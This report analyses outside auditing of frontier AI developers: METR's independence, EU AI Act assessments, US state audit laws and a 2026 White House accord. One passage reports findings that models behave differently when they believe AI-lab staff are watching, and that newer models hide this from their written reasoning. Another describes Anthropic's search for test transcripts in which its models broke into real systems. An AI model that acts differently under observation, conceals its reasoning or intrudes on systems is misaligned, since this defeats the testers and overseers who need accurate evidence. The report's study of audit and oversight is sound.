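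Personal ties can matter as much as money to an auditor's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered no. METR shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories and has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also considered METR too small for the job and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

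METR has been open about needing companies' goodwill. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR said that it offered the silent exit partly to preserve good relations with the companies, and that it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, but it still stood by its conclusions. Its reviews of Anthropic show that it will criticise a company it depends on, but not what it would do if the criticism threatened its access.

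Working inside the company may make auditors less independent. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also argued that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An auditor who stays away from the staff may be more independent but will understand less of what the company does. Employing several evaluators, as the letter proposes, would at least make it harder for one team that is friendly with the staff to decide the result.

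Testing methods are another weakness. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers when they believed the user worked at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that newer ones no longer do, which makes the change harder for testers to spot. Chiodo proposed sampling a model's behaviour when it does not suspect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt replied that this would not reveal new problems before they happened. An audit of the whole organisation relies less on such tests, since auditors can also examine records and question staff, but it still needs some way to judge the model.

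All these weaknesses can lead to false reassurance. A headline that METR agrees with Anthropic about low risk would be accurate but leave out all of METR's criticisms of the argument. Assurance levels could help, because readers would at least learn how deep the audit had gone.

Anthropic's experience suggests that outside checks can help even before the evaluator publishes anything. The company searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's own staff found the fourth case, but they might not have looked at those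 transcripts if they had not been preparing to share them.

### Who did the task force's work?

Nobody appears to have convened the task force as the 2020 report proposed it. AVERI came closest to doing the task force's research with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers access, standards and the supply of auditors. Its lead author also led the 2020 report. But AVERI is a single institute with a position to promote, whereas the task force was meant to represent a coalition and compare options. AVERI's proposal is also limited to frontier developers, so it doesn't address which other uses of AI should be audited first.

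The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has the broader backing, with signatories from universities, evaluation organisations and civil society, and it covers working conditions that METR and others have begun to try out. It calls for funding arrangements that would continue after unflattering findings but, like the 2020 report, does not specify who should pay.

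## Which laws and agreements now call for outside checks?

By December 2026 the European Union, several American states and the White House had adopted rules or agreements that call for outside checks on AI. Illinois comes closest to the third-party audit that "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" described, because its law requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The EU's AI Act covers many more companies, but most of them will assess their own systems.

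| Instrument | Subject of the check | Outside checker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Some biometric systems and some regulated products | Notified body | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The models and their providers | The Commission's AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Law; power available since August 2026 |
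| EU Code of Practice | Models that could pose systemic risks | Evaluators chosen by the company | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent auditor, every year | Law, enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | State agency | Law, enacted in 2026 |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Voluntary |

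### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. AI also counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift.

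Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. This process is called a conformity assessment, and Article 43 determines who carries it out.

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers assess their own systems through an internal procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Each provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented.

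Kahn therefore overstated the Act's requirements when he wrote in Fortune in January 2026 that AI used to underwrite loans, determine eligibility for social benefits or determine medical care must undergo an external assessment before it goes on the market. This common description of the Act is wrong for loans and benefits, which both belong to the fifth area of Annex III. The hypothetical hiring software would not need an outside assessment either, since employment is the fourth area. The description is right for some medical AI, because EU law already requires outside assessment of many medical devices.

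Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. A provider that fully applies the official technical standards may either assess its own system or use a notified body. If the standards do not exist and the Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, the provider must use a notified body. The standards are late, so some biometric providers may have to use one when the rules start to apply. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

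Manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI follow the assessment procedure in the safety laws for those products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to clarify that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following official standards. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also follows standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

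When a notified body takes part, it can get much more than black-box access. It examines the provider's documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. It can demand further tests or run its own. If other methods are not enough, it can ask to examine the trained model, including its parameters. For regulated products, the Omnibus added an assessment of the provider's quality management, with periodic follow-up audits.

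If the system fails, the notified body refuses a certificate and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The notified body tells the provider why it refused, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the full assessment.

Notified bodies resemble the private expert organisations in the 2020 report, except that a member state must approve them. A biometric provider can generally choose its notified body and pays it, which creates the familiar conflict of interest. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

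### Later dates, and records for auditors

Providers do not have to complete these assessments yet. The Omnibus moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. EU legislators blamed the postponement on delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. They also let notified bodies that already work under product-safety laws temporarily assess AI if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

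Systems already on the market when the duties start need no conformity assessment unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without one. Software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

The Act's record-keeping requirements correspond to parts of the audit trail that Brundage and colleagues proposed. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documentation of the system's design, data and testing for ten years. Under the amended Act, this documentation must contain the information authorities and notified bodies need to assess compliance.

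An investigator could use the documentation to see how the company tested its hiring software, and the logs to see what the software did in use. But the company only has to keep the logs for six months. If rejected applicants took a year to notice a pattern and complain, the entries about them might already be gone. The logging duties also don't start until December 2027 for Annex III uses, though many of these systems are already in use.

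The Omnibus also affects another difficulty in the hiring example, which is knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Providers may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read strictly, this could allow a company to measure discrimination in its own software but prevent a private auditor from repeating the calculation with the same data.

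### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how their providers can comply.

Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the Code's process, or if the company searched early enough for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

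Both exceptions have practical reasons, since repeating a full evaluation for every small update would be expensive and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company first judges whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to be exempt. The shortage of evaluators also weakens the promise most when demand for them is highest.

Under the Code, companies also give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the most capable version on the market and a version with the fewest safety measures. There is again an exception for similarly safe models. The company reports its evaluations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publishes a summary where necessary.

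Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused when the Code opened for signature, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show this in other ways. The recitals to the Omnibus describe the Code as having "limited legal effect", since following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model for compliance or systemic risks without relying on evaluators chosen by the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. Under EU rules, experts on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office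 should be independent of every AI provider.

Unlike METR's reviews, an evaluation under Article 92 comes with a legal right of access and a regulator that can act on the result. But the Commission does not have to conduct these evaluations, so Article 92 does not provide regular audits. The evaluations also concern the model more than the company's conduct.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office wider powers over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter the company's premises, examine records and ask staff for explanations. The office can bring in independent auditors to help with monitoring, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection. But officials have a right to enter only premises in the EU, and most leading developers do their main work elsewhere.

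### American state laws

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also has rules on access and on keeping and publishing the audit results. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff offered input on the bill's wording.

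SB 315 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself. An auditor can therefore compare the company's conduct with specific written commitments, much as Brundage and colleagues wanted. However, the developer writes these commitments itself, and cautious lawyers might keep them vague. The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, so it does little about discrimination by hiring software.

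California has started with laws about the auditors themselves. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of stakeholders to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations". The idea may come partly from Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market, whose licensed private regulators resemble these organisations. A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

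The SB 813 working groups are the nearest official equivalent to the task force that "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended in 2020, and the law requires a particular agency to convene them. Their work could also matter for AB 1405's register, because being listed does not show that someone is competent. A broad definition of "AI audit" might shut out academics and small non-profits that test models without selling audits, while a narrow one would let companies avoid the register by calling the work an evaluation.

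Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires the legislature's technology commission to study a licensing system for independent verifiers and recommend legislation. The bill does not itself create a licence or require audits. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

The Coalition compares these verifiers to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The case only partly supports the argument about reputation, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great deal to lose, and its collapse came too late to help Enron's investors.

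California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and does not require an audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were.

SB 53 nonetheless makes AI companies legally accountable for some of the claims that Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to check. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the penalty deters a company only if somebody can discover that its statements are false. The law helps by protecting employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require outside audits.

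The title of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies gain some ability to verify those disclosures. Singer and his co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step, but conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. They report that the law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It is harder to establish whether the 2020 recommendation directly influenced any of these laws.

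New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require them to hire an auditor.

Illinois has ordered audits, while California is still organising work on standards for auditors and Virginia is studying whether to license them. So the first auditors in Illinois may have to choose many of their own methods. The state laws also face federal opposition. Kahn reported in January that President Trump had signed an executive order intended to crack down on states that regulate AI, although the administration had not yet proposed a national standard to replace their rules.

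### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
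- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with problems.

One complaint about earlier evaluations was that companies could ignore the results. The board committee addresses this by giving the auditor a route to people who can overrule the managers. But the four layers do not include publication, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. The accord also creates no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the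 accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House announced some. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

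These pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline requires an auditor to finish an audit, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It could also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would presumably use. The standards are internal, so an auditor might truthfully report that a company met them even if they were low. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could reduce this problem.

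According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system.

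Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. These remedies would suit her company, and strict accreditation could favour established firms over newer evaluators, including non-profits like METR. But the gap she describes is real, and the AI Evaluator Forum, which has different interests, asked for similar rules on independence and conflicts of interest. Desai also accepts that assurance firms like hers need help from technical specialists who understand how models behave.

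The signatories could fill part of the gap by adopting the AI Assurance Levels or the AEF-1 standard, without waiting for a new law. The accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. For now, a signatory faces no legal penalty under the accord for ignoring its auditor's findings.
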